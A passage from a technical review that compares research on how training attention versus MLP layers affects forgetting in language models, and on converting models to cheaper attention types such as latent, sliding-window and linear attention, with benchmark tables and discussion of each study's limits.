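Here $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model saved before the current task, and $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ comes from the model being trained. The temperature $\tau$ adjusts how flat both sets of probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is an average over up to 1,000 tokens in each answer. All the examples come from the new task, so the method needs no old training data.

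With this penalty, a model with tuned MLP weights learned well and forgot little, so the penalty prevented most of the forgetting that MLP tuning otherwise caused, without freezing any MLP weights.

The same approach failed in the Korean experiment. A KL penalty removed 96% of the forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning, even at the weakest setting Han and colleagues tried. To learn Korean, a model has to change its predictions on Korean text, but the penalty holds those predictions in place. A model learning to count or read a clock can keep far more of its old behaviour.

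### Training MLP weights with less forgetting

In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025) trained only parts of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. They first estimated how much each entry in a layer's output contributes to the model's answers on MMLU. To do this, they scaled the entry's contribution from zero to its normal value in seven steps and averaged the effect on the answer's score. They then trained the weights that produce the entries that mattered least, choosing the same number of entries in every layer.

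Using this method, they taught Llama 3.1-8B to call software functions by training 30% of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, or 563 million weights. Its scores on six unrelated tests fell by an average of 1.2% of their original values. A publicly released model was trained on the same data with LoRA applied throughout the network. It had only 42 million trainable weights, but its scores fell by 16.1%. The two models did about equally well at calling functions (58.9% and 58.3%). The number of trained weights can't explain the difference in forgetting, because the model with far more of them forgot less.

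In these comparisons, Wang and colleagues used released models as baselines and did not retrain them under matched conditions, so differences in learning rate or training length may account for part of the gap. In their other experiment, the fully fine-tuned baseline scored zero on three of the six tests, including WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing should score about 50%. A zero there suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form, so the score is a poor measure of what the model still knew.

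It is also unclear how much choosing low-importance weights contributed. In a smaller model with 10% of the output entries trainable, the method caused an average loss of 8.9%. Picking the least important entries without balancing them across layers raised the loss to 30.5%, and picking the most important ones raised it to 39.0%. Spreading the changes evenly across layers apparently reduced the loss more than avoiding the important entries did.

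Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, added new MLP weights for the new task. They duplicated the inner units of each MLP layer and halved the weights leading out of them:

$$\big[\,Y \;\; Y\,\big]\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12 W_{\mathrm{down}}\\[2pt] \tfrac12 W_{\mathrm{down}}\end{bmatrix} = Y\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

where $Y$ holds the outputs of the original units. The enlarged model starts out giving exactly the same answers as before. Training then changes only the copies, which in Gemma 3-1B amount to about 60% of the original number of weights.

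With this method, the model learned about as much as with full fine-tuning on four tasks, including translation and science questions, except on mathematics. There, a variant that also trains the original units' incoming weights did better. WinoGrande scores barely changed. The same pattern held in a 4-billion-parameter model. Enlarging the attention layers instead gave worse results.

Freezing the original units does not fully protect what they store, because after the duplication they supply only half of the layer's original output. The trained copies supply the other half, so they must also have kept most of their original function. But Adila and colleagues measured retention only with WinoGrande, which tests common sense about which person or thing a sentence refers to. Full fine-tuning pushed that score close to zero on two tasks, again far below chance. The method clearly kept the model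 able to answer in the expected form, but the WinoGrande score is weak evidence of whether the model kept its facts.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*. They trained the first MLP matrix in each block of OPT-1.3b, an older model whose MLP units output exactly zero when their input is negative. A typical unit outputs zero on most tokens, and 96% of unit outputs are zero overall. Small changes to a unit's weights therefore don't affect most old text, and the method only needs to protect the unit on the tokens that activate it.

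After every training step, their per-unit projector removes the part of each unit's accumulated change that would alter its response to some of those tokens. If $u$ is the change to one unit's weights and the rows of $A$ are the old inputs to protect, the update is

$$u \leftarrow u - A^{\top}\big(AA^{\top} + \rho I\big)^{-1}A\,u$$

with $\rho$ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. When $\rho$ is negligible, $Au$ becomes zero, so the unit responds to the protected tokens as it did before. Its weights can still change in every other direction.

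Training these matrices in the ordinary way on Wikipedia articles raised the loss on old text by about 0.27 nats. Restricting each unit in an average of 47 of its 2,049 possible directions removed 96% of that forgetting. With a slightly looser restriction, average accuracy on five standard tests fell by 1.0 point instead of 2.9.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the number of restricted directions the same and varied which ones they restricted:

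| Restriction (about 23.5 directions per unit) | Forgetting, in nats |
|---|---|
| Tokens that activate the unit | 0.025 |
| Random tokens | 0.057 |
| Tokens on which the unit is most firmly silent | 0.091 |
| Freezing whole units, same total | 0.210 |

Forgetting varied eightfold with the same number of restrictions, so the direction of a change matters a lot. Freezing whole units caused the most forgetting and also reduced learning. Attention-only tuning is a crude restriction of the same kind, since it freezes every MLP weight whether or not changing it would do harm. However, the projector depends on units that output exactly zero, and most recent models use smoother gated units that rarely do.

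### Forgetting in the output embeddings

Han and colleagues trace much of the forgetting to the matrix that produces the token scores, which is outside both attention and the MLP layers. They call this matrix the output embedding. It has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream vector. Full fine-tuning also changes this matrix, while LoRA normally leaves it frozen.

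Suppose a model trains on Korean text in which a certain English word never appears. If $w_t$ is the row for that word, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the word's predicted probability, $h$ is the final residual stream vector, and the indicator equals 1 only when the word is the correct next token $y$. For an absent word the indicator is always zero, so every step pushes $w_t$ away from $h$ and lowers the word's score. The push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny, but it never reverses.

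The usual training algorithm, Adam, magnifies it. Leaving aside a small term that shrinks all the weights, Adam changes a weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is a running estimate of its size, and $\epsilon$ is normally 0.00000001. When the gradient keeps the same sign, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are about equal in size, and the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate however small the gradient is.

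The proposed fix is to raise $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 for this one matrix. Across seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting caused by Korean text, usually without reducing learning. The exception was Pythia-410M, where two of six runs gained little protection and learned less.

To check that location mattered and not just the number of weights frozen, the researchers froze equal numbers of weights in different parts of the model. In five models, freezing the least active weights of the output embedding reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%. Freezing the same number in the input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, reduced it by less than 3%, and freezing that many in the transformer blocks reduced it by 0.4% to 12%.

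This control also froze the least active weights in the blocks, which favors the output-embedding account. Freezing block weights that were more active removed up to 57% of the forgetting, though it also reduced learning. The blocks evidently contribute a good deal to forgetting, but the matched control doesn't separate the effect of their attention weights from that of their MLP weights.

The account helps explain LoRA's reputation for forgetting little. When Han and colleagues let LoRA training change the output embedding of Qwen2.5-0.5B as well, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. Full fine-tuning changes the output embedding and LoRA on attention doesn't, which is another reason the two may forget different amounts. But Zhu and colleagues kept the output embedding frozen when they trained either attention or the MLP layers, so changes to it can't explain the gap they found between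 those two.

The account also seems to apply mainly when the new text uses different vocabulary. In Hui and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiment, freezing the input and output embeddings along with half of each block lowered the average score on factual questions from 18.1 to 13.7.

### What happens when attention is frozen?

Han and colleagues also froze whole components while training models to follow instructions, once with English data (Alpaca) and once with Korean data (KoAlpaca). Freezing attention is close to the reverse of attention-only tuning, because it leaves the MLP layers free to change. The figures show how much each freeze reduced forgetting and changed the amount learned, relative to full fine-tuning.

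| Model and data | Attention frozen: forgetting removed | Attention frozen: learning | MLP frozen: forgetting removed | MLP frozen: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, English | 16.0% | −1.0% | 27.9% | −5.8% |
| Pythia-410M, Korean | 42.7% | −0.7% | 8.2% | −23.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B, English | 7.0% | −0.5% | 39.7% | −3.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B, Korean | 30.2% | +0.4% | 47.8% | −16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, English | 17.2% | −1.5% | 44.8% | −15.4% |
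| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Korean | 15.5% | +0.1% | 26.1% | −26.3% |

Freezing the MLP layers prevented more forgetting than freezing attention in five of the six cases, which favours attention-only tuning, but it always reduced learning more. Freezing attention barely reduced learning and still prevented between 7% and 43% of the forgetting, which suggests that training attention also causes some forgetting. For Pythia-410M on Korean data, freezing attention was clearly better for both learning and forgetting.

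Han and colleagues caution against reading these percentages as each component's share of the damage. Freezing one component changes what all the others learn, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. The MLP layers also have many more weights than attention, and the experiment doesn't correct for that. The researchers say their design can't show whether attention makes a separate contribution.

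One of their own results shows that such a freeze can be misleading. Freezing the whole output embedding of Pythia-410M during Korean instruction training made forgetting slightly worse, while raising $\epsilon$ for the same matrix removed 30% of the forgetting. Their explanation is that the rows for common tokens learn to compensate for drift in the rows for absent tokens, and freezing the whole matrix prevents both.

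### How much of the advantage is left?

The number of trained weights alone explains little of attention's advantage. Zhu and colleagues saw little forgetting in LLaVA-OneVision even when they trained the much larger gate and up matrices, and LoKI and the per-unit projector support the same conclusion.

Differences in how much the models learned probably explain more, though not everything. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention-only tuning taught the model nearly as much as MLP tuning, without lowering the held-out average. This is the best evidence that attention is safer to train, but it comes from only one order of tasks. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention-only tuning produced almost the same amount of learning and forgetting as training the gate and up matrices.

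Attention-only tuning therefore has an advantage over ordinary MLP training in these image-and-text models, but little or none over MLP training that limits output shift or freezes $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. It is a convenient way to reduce forgetting, but its success is poor evidence that the MLP layers store the facts.

None of these studies included the experiment that would separate the explanations. Researchers would train only attention in one copy of a text model and an equal number of MLP weights in another, with the embeddings frozen in both. The MLP weights should come from every block, because LoKI's results suggest that concentrating changes in a few layers does extra damage. Researchers would need to train each version at several learning rates, to compare forgetting at the same level of learning, and repeat the runs to see how much of the difference is chance.

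Researchers would have to test facts in more than one format and measure how much the model's outputs shift on both the new task and unrelated text. If the model with fine-tuned MLP layers still lost more facts than the attention-only model when both had learned the new task equally well and their outputs on it had shifted equally, that would support the idea that MLP layers store facts. If the gap appeared only in tests that require a particular answer format, the cause would more likely be a change in how the model answers questions.

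## How is a model's attention replaced without retraining everything?

Developers usually replace attention because it needs a lot of memory and computation on long texts. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with every token. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-1.7B needs a 7,168 MB cache for a 64K-token input, about twice the memory its weights take up. Reading a long input also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons between queries and keys grows with the square of the input's length (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). An input twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

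Architecture conversion takes a finished model and replaces only its attention, using a kind that needs less compute. This avoids pretraining a new model, which takes a lot of compute. The Qwen3 models, for example, were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Unlike fine-tuning, conversion aims to make the converted model (the student) behave exactly as the original (the teacher) did. The new attention has to be trained, but the other weights could in principle stay as they are.

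### Three cheaper kinds of attention

Latent attention caches a compressed vector for each token and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

$$c = xW_C, \qquad K = cW_{CK}, \qquad V = cW_{CV}$$

The cache holds only $c$ and a small extra key that records the token's position. Each layer of Qwen3-8B normally caches 2,048 numbers per token. Latent attention can reduce this to 576, with 512 for $c$ and 64 for position. *MLAfication* (Wang, Xie and Ji, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and K3, and the GLM-5 series among the large models that use this design.

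In sliding-window attention, each token can attend only to the most recent $w$ tokens, so the cache stops growing once it holds $w$ tokens. Older information can still reach a token indirectly, because each layer can pass it forward by up to one window. However, models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) notes that performance collapses when these "attention sinks" drop out of the window. A simple fix is to keep the first four tokens visible at all times.

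Linear attention replaces the cache with a summary of fixed size. It approximates the exponential inside the softmax by a product of two feature maps, $\exp(qk^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}) \approx \phi(q)\,\phi(k)^{\top}$, which allows the model to add up the contributions of past tokens as it goes:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top}v_t, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top}, \qquad o_t = \frac{\phi(q_t)\,S_t}{\phi(q_t)\,z_t}$$

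Here $o_t$ is the output for token $t$ before $W_O$ is applied. $S$ and $z$ stay the same size as the text gets longer, but the model can no longer look up a particular earlier token. Many converted models are therefore hybrids that keep ordinary attention in a few layers.

### Attention Editing, step by step

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Editing*, converted Qwen3-8B in two ways. One version uses latent attention and needs 28% of the original cache. The other, GateSWA, uses a 128-token sliding window in about five of every six layers and full attention in the rest, which cuts the cache to about 17% of the original. GateSWA uses a learned gate instead of keeping the first tokens visible. The gate multiplies each entry of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1, so a token can take in less when nothing in its window is relevant.

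The researchers kept the original $W_O$, which they found worked better, and froze the MLP layers. They initialized nearly all the other attention weights randomly. Many earlier methods calculate the new weights from the old ones, but this requires the two designs to be similar.

With random attention weights, the model can't answer any questions. Training it straight away to imitate the teacher's predictions doesn't work well, because the first layers pass meaningless vectors to later ones and the errors build up with depth. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages.

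In stage one, they trained each new attention layer separately. The layer received its input from the teacher, not from the student's own earlier layers, and had to reproduce the teacher's attention output. The loss for layer $l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \hat U^{(l)} - U^{(l)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^{(l)} \rVert_F^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $U^{(l)}$ holds the teacher's attention outputs for all the tokens in a text, $\hat U^{(l)}$ holds the student's, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A perfect match gives zero, and a layer that output nothing but zeros would score about 1.

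The outputs are compared after $W_O$, so $U^{(l)}$ is exactly what the layer adds to the residual stream. If every new layer matched perfectly, each frozen MLP layer would receive the same input as before and the model's answers would be unchanged. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) uses similar reasoning for image models. If $M_s$ and $M_t$ are the student's and teacher's versions of an MLP layer, and $z_s$ and $z_t$ are their inputs, the difference between their outputs is

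$$M_s(z_s) - M_t(z_t) = \big[M_s(z_s) - M_t(z_s)\big] + \big[M_t(z_s) - M_t(z_t)\big]$$

Copying the MLP weights makes the first bracket zero. The second bracket remains as long as the new attention is imperfect, but matching the attention outputs reduces it.

In stage two, the student ran on its own internal states and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position in the text. This loss has the same form as the KL penalty that Zhu and colleagues added during MLP tuning, where it competed with a new task. Here the only other term is a small one that keeps some of the student's internal vectors aligned with the teacher's. Cheng and colleagues describe this stage as training "the entire student" end to end, but they also state that all the MLP weights stayed frozen, so the phrase presumably means that the error signal passes through the whole model.

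Stage one used 2 billion tokens, mostly fairly easy text. Stage two used 6 billion, with a growing share of mathematics, code and reasoning, because the model was hard to train when difficult material came too early. The 8 billion total is about 1/4,500 of Qwen3's pretraining data. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes these two steps, matching layer outputs and then next-token predictions, as the usual way to convert models to linear attention.

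### What did the converted models keep?

The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent. The model had to answer with a single token in the direct tests, but could reason at length first in thinking mode.

| Test | Original | GateSWA | Latent attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, direct | 96.46 | 96.54 | 96.71 |
| ARC-Challenge, direct | 91.46 | 90.35 | 90.01 |
| MMLU, direct | 74.47 | 73.26 | 71.77 |
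| C-Eval, direct | 77.04 | 76.82 | 73.70 |
| C-Eval, thinking | 83.80 | 78.90 | 79.20 |
| GSM8K, thinking | 95.98 | 94.31 | 95.00 |

Both versions could answer nothing at first but recovered most of the original model's ability. The same was true of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each layer has many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. Its MMLU score fell from 78.68% to 77.24% with GateSWA and 76.99% with latent attention. Its C-Eval score in thinking mode again fell furthest, from 86.40% to just over 81% in both versions.

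Cheng and colleagues suggest that the frozen MLP layers explain the good results. On their account, MLP layers store knowledge and attention retrieves it, so the model kept its knowledge and only had to relearn how to retrieve it. They use this to explain the slight rise on ARC-Easy, but the larger of the two gains there is about six questions out of 2,376, which could easily be chance.

A more serious weakness is that every version had frozen MLP layers, so the experiment can't show that freezing them helped. Imitating the teacher may have been enough to preserve the model's abilities, since a similar penalty preserved most of them when Zhu and colleagues trained the MLP layers.

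The explanation also fits poorly with the lower score on C-Eval, a test of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues say that knowledge questions depend more directly on what the model has stored, while in mathematics step-by-step reasoning can make up for a weakness. But if the stored knowledge is intact, the loss must have another cause, such as worse retrieval. Intact storage would then explain steady scores and worse retrieval would explain lower ones, so these scores can't test the explanation.

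The direct C-Eval results suggest that GateSWA lost few facts. Its score fell by only 0.22 points on the direct test, or three questions if the researchers used the 1,346-question validation split, but by 4.90 points in thinking mode. Lost facts should have lowered both scores, so the conversion may instead have damaged the model's long reasoning or the form of its answers. The version with latent attention is harder to interpret because it lost 3.34 points on the direct test and 4.60 in thinking mode.

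Some of the losses might also come from the training text, which probably differed from Qwen's own. Wang, Xie and Ji checked for this in their conversions by training an unconverted copy of each model on the same data. They froze the MLP layers, the embeddings and $W_O$, and trained only the query, key and value side of attention. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.0 point lower on MMLU than the unconverted copy when its cache was cut by 44%, and 3.9 points lower when it was cut by 81%, even though the 81% version had 24 times as much training. The MLP weights were identical in both versions, so the larger loss must come from the attention.

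Freezing the MLP layers has practical benefits even if they don't store the facts. Wang, Xie and Ji trained only 0.91 billion of Qwen3-8B's 8.19 billion weights, which saves memory during training. The teacher and student can share one copy of the frozen weights. In mixture-of-experts models, freezing also helps preserve how tokens are distributed among the alternative MLPs.

### Frozen for the search, trained for the final model

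Jet-Nemotron is a family of hybrid models that Gu and colleagues built from Qwen2.5. They froze the MLP layers while searching for the best attention design, which made it practical to test many alternatives on a model of realistic size.

They first had to decide which layers should keep full attention. They added a linear-attention path beside the original attention in every layer, then trained the enlarged network while switching at random between the two paths. They could then test any combination of full and linear attention layers without training a new model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, only two attention layers were critical for MMLU. Two or three were critical for finding information in a text, though not necessarily the same ones.

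Next they compared kinds of linear attention, keeping the MLP layers frozen and training on 50 billion tokens. The five existing kinds they trained scored between 48.9% and 55.8% on MMLU. Their own design, JetBlock, scored 56.3%, and 58.1% after they adjusted the number and size of its heads. The original model scored 59.5%, so replacing its attention while the MLP layers stayed frozen lost between 1.4 and 10.6 points, depending on the design.

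The resulting 2-billion-parameter model has two layers with full attention, two with sliding windows and JetBlock in the rest. Its cache takes up 154 MB for a 64K-token input. Gu and colleagues included the sliding windows for multiple-choice tests because they found that softmax attention helps a model match its answer to the right option. Part of the MMLU loss in other conversions may therefore come from difficulty matching answers to options rather than from missing knowledge.

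The MLP layers stayed frozen only through the 50-billion-token stage. Gu and colleagues then trained the full model on another 350 billion tokens, including high-quality mathematics and code. The finished model scored 60.8% on MMLU, slightly above the original, but this can't be credited to freezing the MLP layers. FlashMorph, described in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), similarly trains only the new linear-attention branches at first, then all the student's weights during distillation.

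### LoLCATs and the limits of freezing

An earlier method kept the MLP layers frozen throughout. In *LoLCATs*, Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024) converted models with up to 405 billion parameters, keeping softmax attention for the latest 64 tokens and using linear attention for older ones. They first trained the feature maps $\phi$, and a weight that balances the two kinds of attention, to reproduce the original attention outputs. They then applied rank-8 LoRA to $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ and trained the model to predict the next token. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the two steps together took only 40 million tokens.

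Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher than before on five tests of common sense and school science, but its MMLU score fell from 66.6% to 52.8%. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, and its MMLU score fell from 62.4% to 51.4%. The MMLU prompts contained five worked examples and the other tests had none, which left much more of the MMLU text outside the 64-token window.

The first step mattered most in the largest models. The table shows MMLU accuracy, in percent, with and without it.

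| Model | Original | LoLCATs | First step skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.11 | 54.88 | 51.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.80 | 67.70 | 28.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 82.98 | 72.20 | 33.86 |

The researchers appear to have used LoRA on the attention projections in both versions. If so, the MLP weights were the same, and the 405-billion-parameter model's score ranged from 34% to 83% depending on how well its attention worked.

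Later work showed that the linear part of LoLCATs contributes little. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) tested a converted Llama 3.1 8B released by the LoLCATs team. The model scored 58.89% on MMLU with both parts on, 55.63% with the window alone and 23.09% with linear attention alone.

Restricting attention to a window can work better than converting it, without any training. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues took the original Llama 3.1 8B and limited each token to attending to 64 others, including the first four in the text. MMLU fell from 65.4% to 60.6%, compared with 54.9% for LoLCATs. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working, the same restriction cut the score from 50.8% to 2.7%, but a 512-token window brought it back to 49.2%. No weights had changed, so the drop was not caused by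 forgetting. The short window probably left out too much of the problem or of the model's own working.

### Taking attention away altogether

Benfeghoul and colleagues also set the output of every attention layer to zero, which leaves

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)})\big)$$

Each token's vector now depends on that token alone. In "The capital of France is", no information about France can reach "is". Every MLP weight is still in place, but the MLP layers never receive a vector that combines "France" with "capital".

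For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced MMLU accuracy from 68.05% to 22.95%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every question. Without attention, it must choose the same letter every time, so its score is the share of questions for which that letter is right. Llama 3 8B also scored 22.95%, while Mistral 7B scored 25.51%, which would fit a different letter. Llama 3.1's scores on the other five tests also fell close to chance.

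The researchers also tested partial replacements. In the versions below, they trained only the feature maps of the linear attention and left the MLP weights and the four original attention projections unchanged.

| Attention available to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 68.05% |
| 64-token window and linear attention | 50.11% |
| 64-token window only | 43.51% |
| Linear attention only | 25.04% |
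| None | 22.95% |

Adding a 64-token window to the version with linear attention raised its score from 25.04% to 50.11% with no further training. The window can't have supplied any facts, so the knowledge behind the additional correct answers must already have been in the weights, where the model couldn't use it. A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a conversion has erased anything, and freezing the MLP layers doesn't guarantee that a model can still answer.

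The experiment doesn't show that the facts are in the MLP layers, though. Setting the attention outputs to zero both stops information from moving between tokens and removes any facts that $W_V$ and $W_O$ may store, so the score would collapse whether the facts were in the MLP layers or in attention.

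## After the architecture changes, is it better to train all the weights?

Training all the weights is usually better, but only once the new attention works reasonably well. If every weight can change from the start, training can damage parts of the model that already worked. Few studies have tried both full and partial training on the same converted model. Their results conflict, partly because the studies froze the MLP layers at different points in the conversion.

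### Freezing at the start

In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) replaced attention in the chat model Zephyr-7B with Mamba, a recurrent component. They assumed that the MLP layers held most of the model's knowledge, so they froze those layers for the first stage of training. To test this choice, they trained versions with and without the freeze for 5,000 steps on answers written by the original model. That is at most about 650 million tokens, if the batches were as large as in their main runs.

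The table gives each version's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and the original model scored 2.02.

| Attention layers kept | Starting weights of the new layers | MLP frozen | MLP trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copied from attention | 3.36 | 66.7 |
| None | Random | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Half | Copied from attention | 2.09 | 9.1 |
| Half | Random | 7.4 | 11.2 |

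Freezing the MLP layers gave better results in all four cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that freezing them focuses the student's training on how tokens interact, so that it imitates attention more closely.

The 66.7 probably reflects unstable training more than lost knowledge. With no attention layers kept and the MLP layers trainable, the model that started from copied weights ended up much worse than the one that started from random weights, despite its better start. Making the MLP layers trainable doesn't force a worse result, because training could leave them almost unchanged. A lower learning rate for the MLP weights might have prevented the damage, but the comparison doesn't include one.

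The researchers froze the MLP layers only at first, then trained every weight in the later stages. They say that training all the weights works better when the student only has to match the teacher's predictions, but they give no scores to support this.

A temporary freeze can also help inside the new attention layers. In *When Perplexity Lies*, Kostelec, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 21 of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that can correct old entries in its summary. They copied $W_V$ and $W_O$ from the original and started $W_Q$ and $W_K$ at random. They trained only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the first 30 million tokens, then everything in the new layers for the next 30 million.

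When they skipped the first of these steps, the perplexity after a further 100 million tokens of end-to-end training was 24.4 instead of 21.3. They attribute this to early training disturbing the copied matrices. Random starting weights can't be the whole reason, because the step helped at least as much when they copied all four matrices. The version without that step also had slightly less training.

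### Training everything after the new layers work

Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, compared partial and full training at a later point. They converted Llama 3.1 8B by replacing every attention layer with a combination of a 512-token sliding window, four initial tokens that stay visible, and mLSTM, a recurrent component with gates that control what it stores and forgets. They first trained the newly added weights to reproduce the original attention outputs. Then, with a budget of 2.5 billion tokens, they tried three ways to train the model end to end:

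- LoRA with a rank of 256
- training the new attention layers, with the MLP layers and embeddings frozen
- training every weight

Full training gave the lowest next-token loss on real text. Training the attention layers came second and LoRA third. All three versions were about equally close to the teacher in KL divergence. The researchers published these results as curves and gave no benchmark scores for the three versions. They write that full fine-tuning "results in considerably improved performance", but they are comparing it with LoRA, not with freezing the MLP layers.

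This is only weak evidence against freezing. The training loss was 0.9 times the next-token loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the teacher. A model with more trainable weights can fit the new text better, which lowers the next-token loss even if it restores none of the original model's abilities. If the goal is to reproduce the teacher, the similar KL values suggest that freezing the MLP layers worked about as well as training them.

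Hauzenberger and colleagues' finished model, with every weight trained, scored 66.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.9% for the original. LoLCATs, which used LoRA on attention alone, scored 52.9% in the same evaluation. Training all the weights may have contributed to the difference, but Hauzenberger and colleagues also used about 140 times as much text and a different kind of attention.

### Freezing the MLP layers late in a conversion

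Kostelec and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. After aligning the new attention layers, they trained their model to match the teacher's predictions, first on 500 million tokens of web text and then on instructions with answers written by Qwen3 models. Some English scores fell as the instruction training went on. The researchers suspected that this training was corrupting facts stored in the MLP layers, so they repeated it with those layers frozen.

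Here are the percentage scores after training on 500 million tokens of instruction data. The models had to write out their answers. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and CMMLU is a Chinese test of the same kind.

| Test | Original | MLP trained | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 70.8 | 64.1 | 61.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | 46.1 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| C-Eval | 42.9 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
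| CMMLU | 45.2 | 38.2 | 27.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 57.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 27.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 35.3 | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 57.1 | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| WinoGrande | 51.2 | 48.1 | 49.8 |

The average score was 41.3% with the MLP layers trained and 34.6% with them frozen. Freezing gave a higher score only on WinoGrande, where even the original model did little better than guessing. The gap in average score widened with more training, from 3.9 points at 250 million tokens to 6.6 at 500 million and 6.9 at 750 million.

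Freezing the MLP layers did not stop most of the declines. Even with them frozen, the GSM8K score fell from 25.1% after 100 million tokens to 17.2% after 750 million. MMLU-Redux is a partial exception. Between 250 and 750 million tokens, its score fell by 2.6 points with the MLP layers trained and by only 0.3 with them frozen, though the model with frozen MLP layers still scored slightly lower at the end.

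When the MLP layers were frozen, scores on C-Eval, a test of Chinese knowledge, rose from 29.9% to 34.5% between 100 and 750 million training tokens, while scores on CMMLU, another such test, fell from 32.8% to 24.6%. The C-Eval prompts contained five worked examples and the CMMLU prompts had none, so the model may have become worse at answering without examples while keeping much of what it knew. Kostelec and colleagues conclude that corrupted knowledge in the MLP layers was not the main cause of the declines, and recommend training those layers.

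Their result has three limits. The MLP layers had already changed during the 500 million tokens of web text, so the experiment doesn't test keeping the original MLP weights throughout, as Cheng and colleagues did in Attention Editing. The comparison also covers only one small model. Finally, the size of the effect depends on how the researchers scored the tests. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each option, the frozen version was slightly ahead, at 40.2% against 39.2%.

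### The attention layers that remain

Both of those versions also kept the seven original attention layers frozen, so neither had all its weights trained. Kostelec and colleagues tested freezing separately, in an earlier version of the model that appears to have kept five original attention layers. Freezing those layers during the instruction stage raised the average on six tests from 36.2% to 41.5%. The researchers think instruction training had been overwriting abilities the attention layers learned in pretraining.

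The best results in this study therefore came from training the new attention layers and the MLP layers while freezing the old attention layers. Attention-only tuning would have been the wrong choice here because it freezes the MLP layers and trains the old attention layers.

*On-Policy Attention Linearization* converts 27 of the 36 attention layers to linear attention in Qwen3-4B and in MiMo-7B, a reasoning model. It first trains only the new layers until they resemble the ones they replaced, then trains every weight to match the teacher's predictions on ordinary text. In the second step, the learning rate for the nine remaining original attention layers is one-tenth of the rate for the new layers.

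In the last step, the student trains on text it writes itself, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. All layers now have the same learning rate. The original attention layers stay trainable because only they can still look up any earlier token directly, so they have to take over the long-range work that the converted layers can no longer do. After training on 3 billion tokens in total, both students matched their teachers at finding a planted fact in texts of up to 32K tokens.

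HALO, the method that Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, also starts by training only the new layers, for 320 million tokens. It then distills the whole model for 1 billion tokens and fine-tunes it on longer texts for another billion. The researchers don't mention freezing any student weights in the last two steps, so presumably all of them train.

The initial freeze helps HALO choose which attention layers to keep. Because the rest of the model hasn't changed, HALO can swap one new layer at a time into the original and measure what the model loses. It then keeps the attention layers that matter most for finding information in a text.

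Training only the new layers for longer doesn't remove the need for end-to-end training. Chen and colleagues extended their first step from 320 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and the final average on tests of common sense and knowledge went from 55.4% to 55.1%. Hauzenberger and colleagues also found that the gains from this step soon level off. Neither result shows that the MLP layers have to be trained, since the end-to-end step could update only the new attention layers.

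### Removing positions and repeating layers

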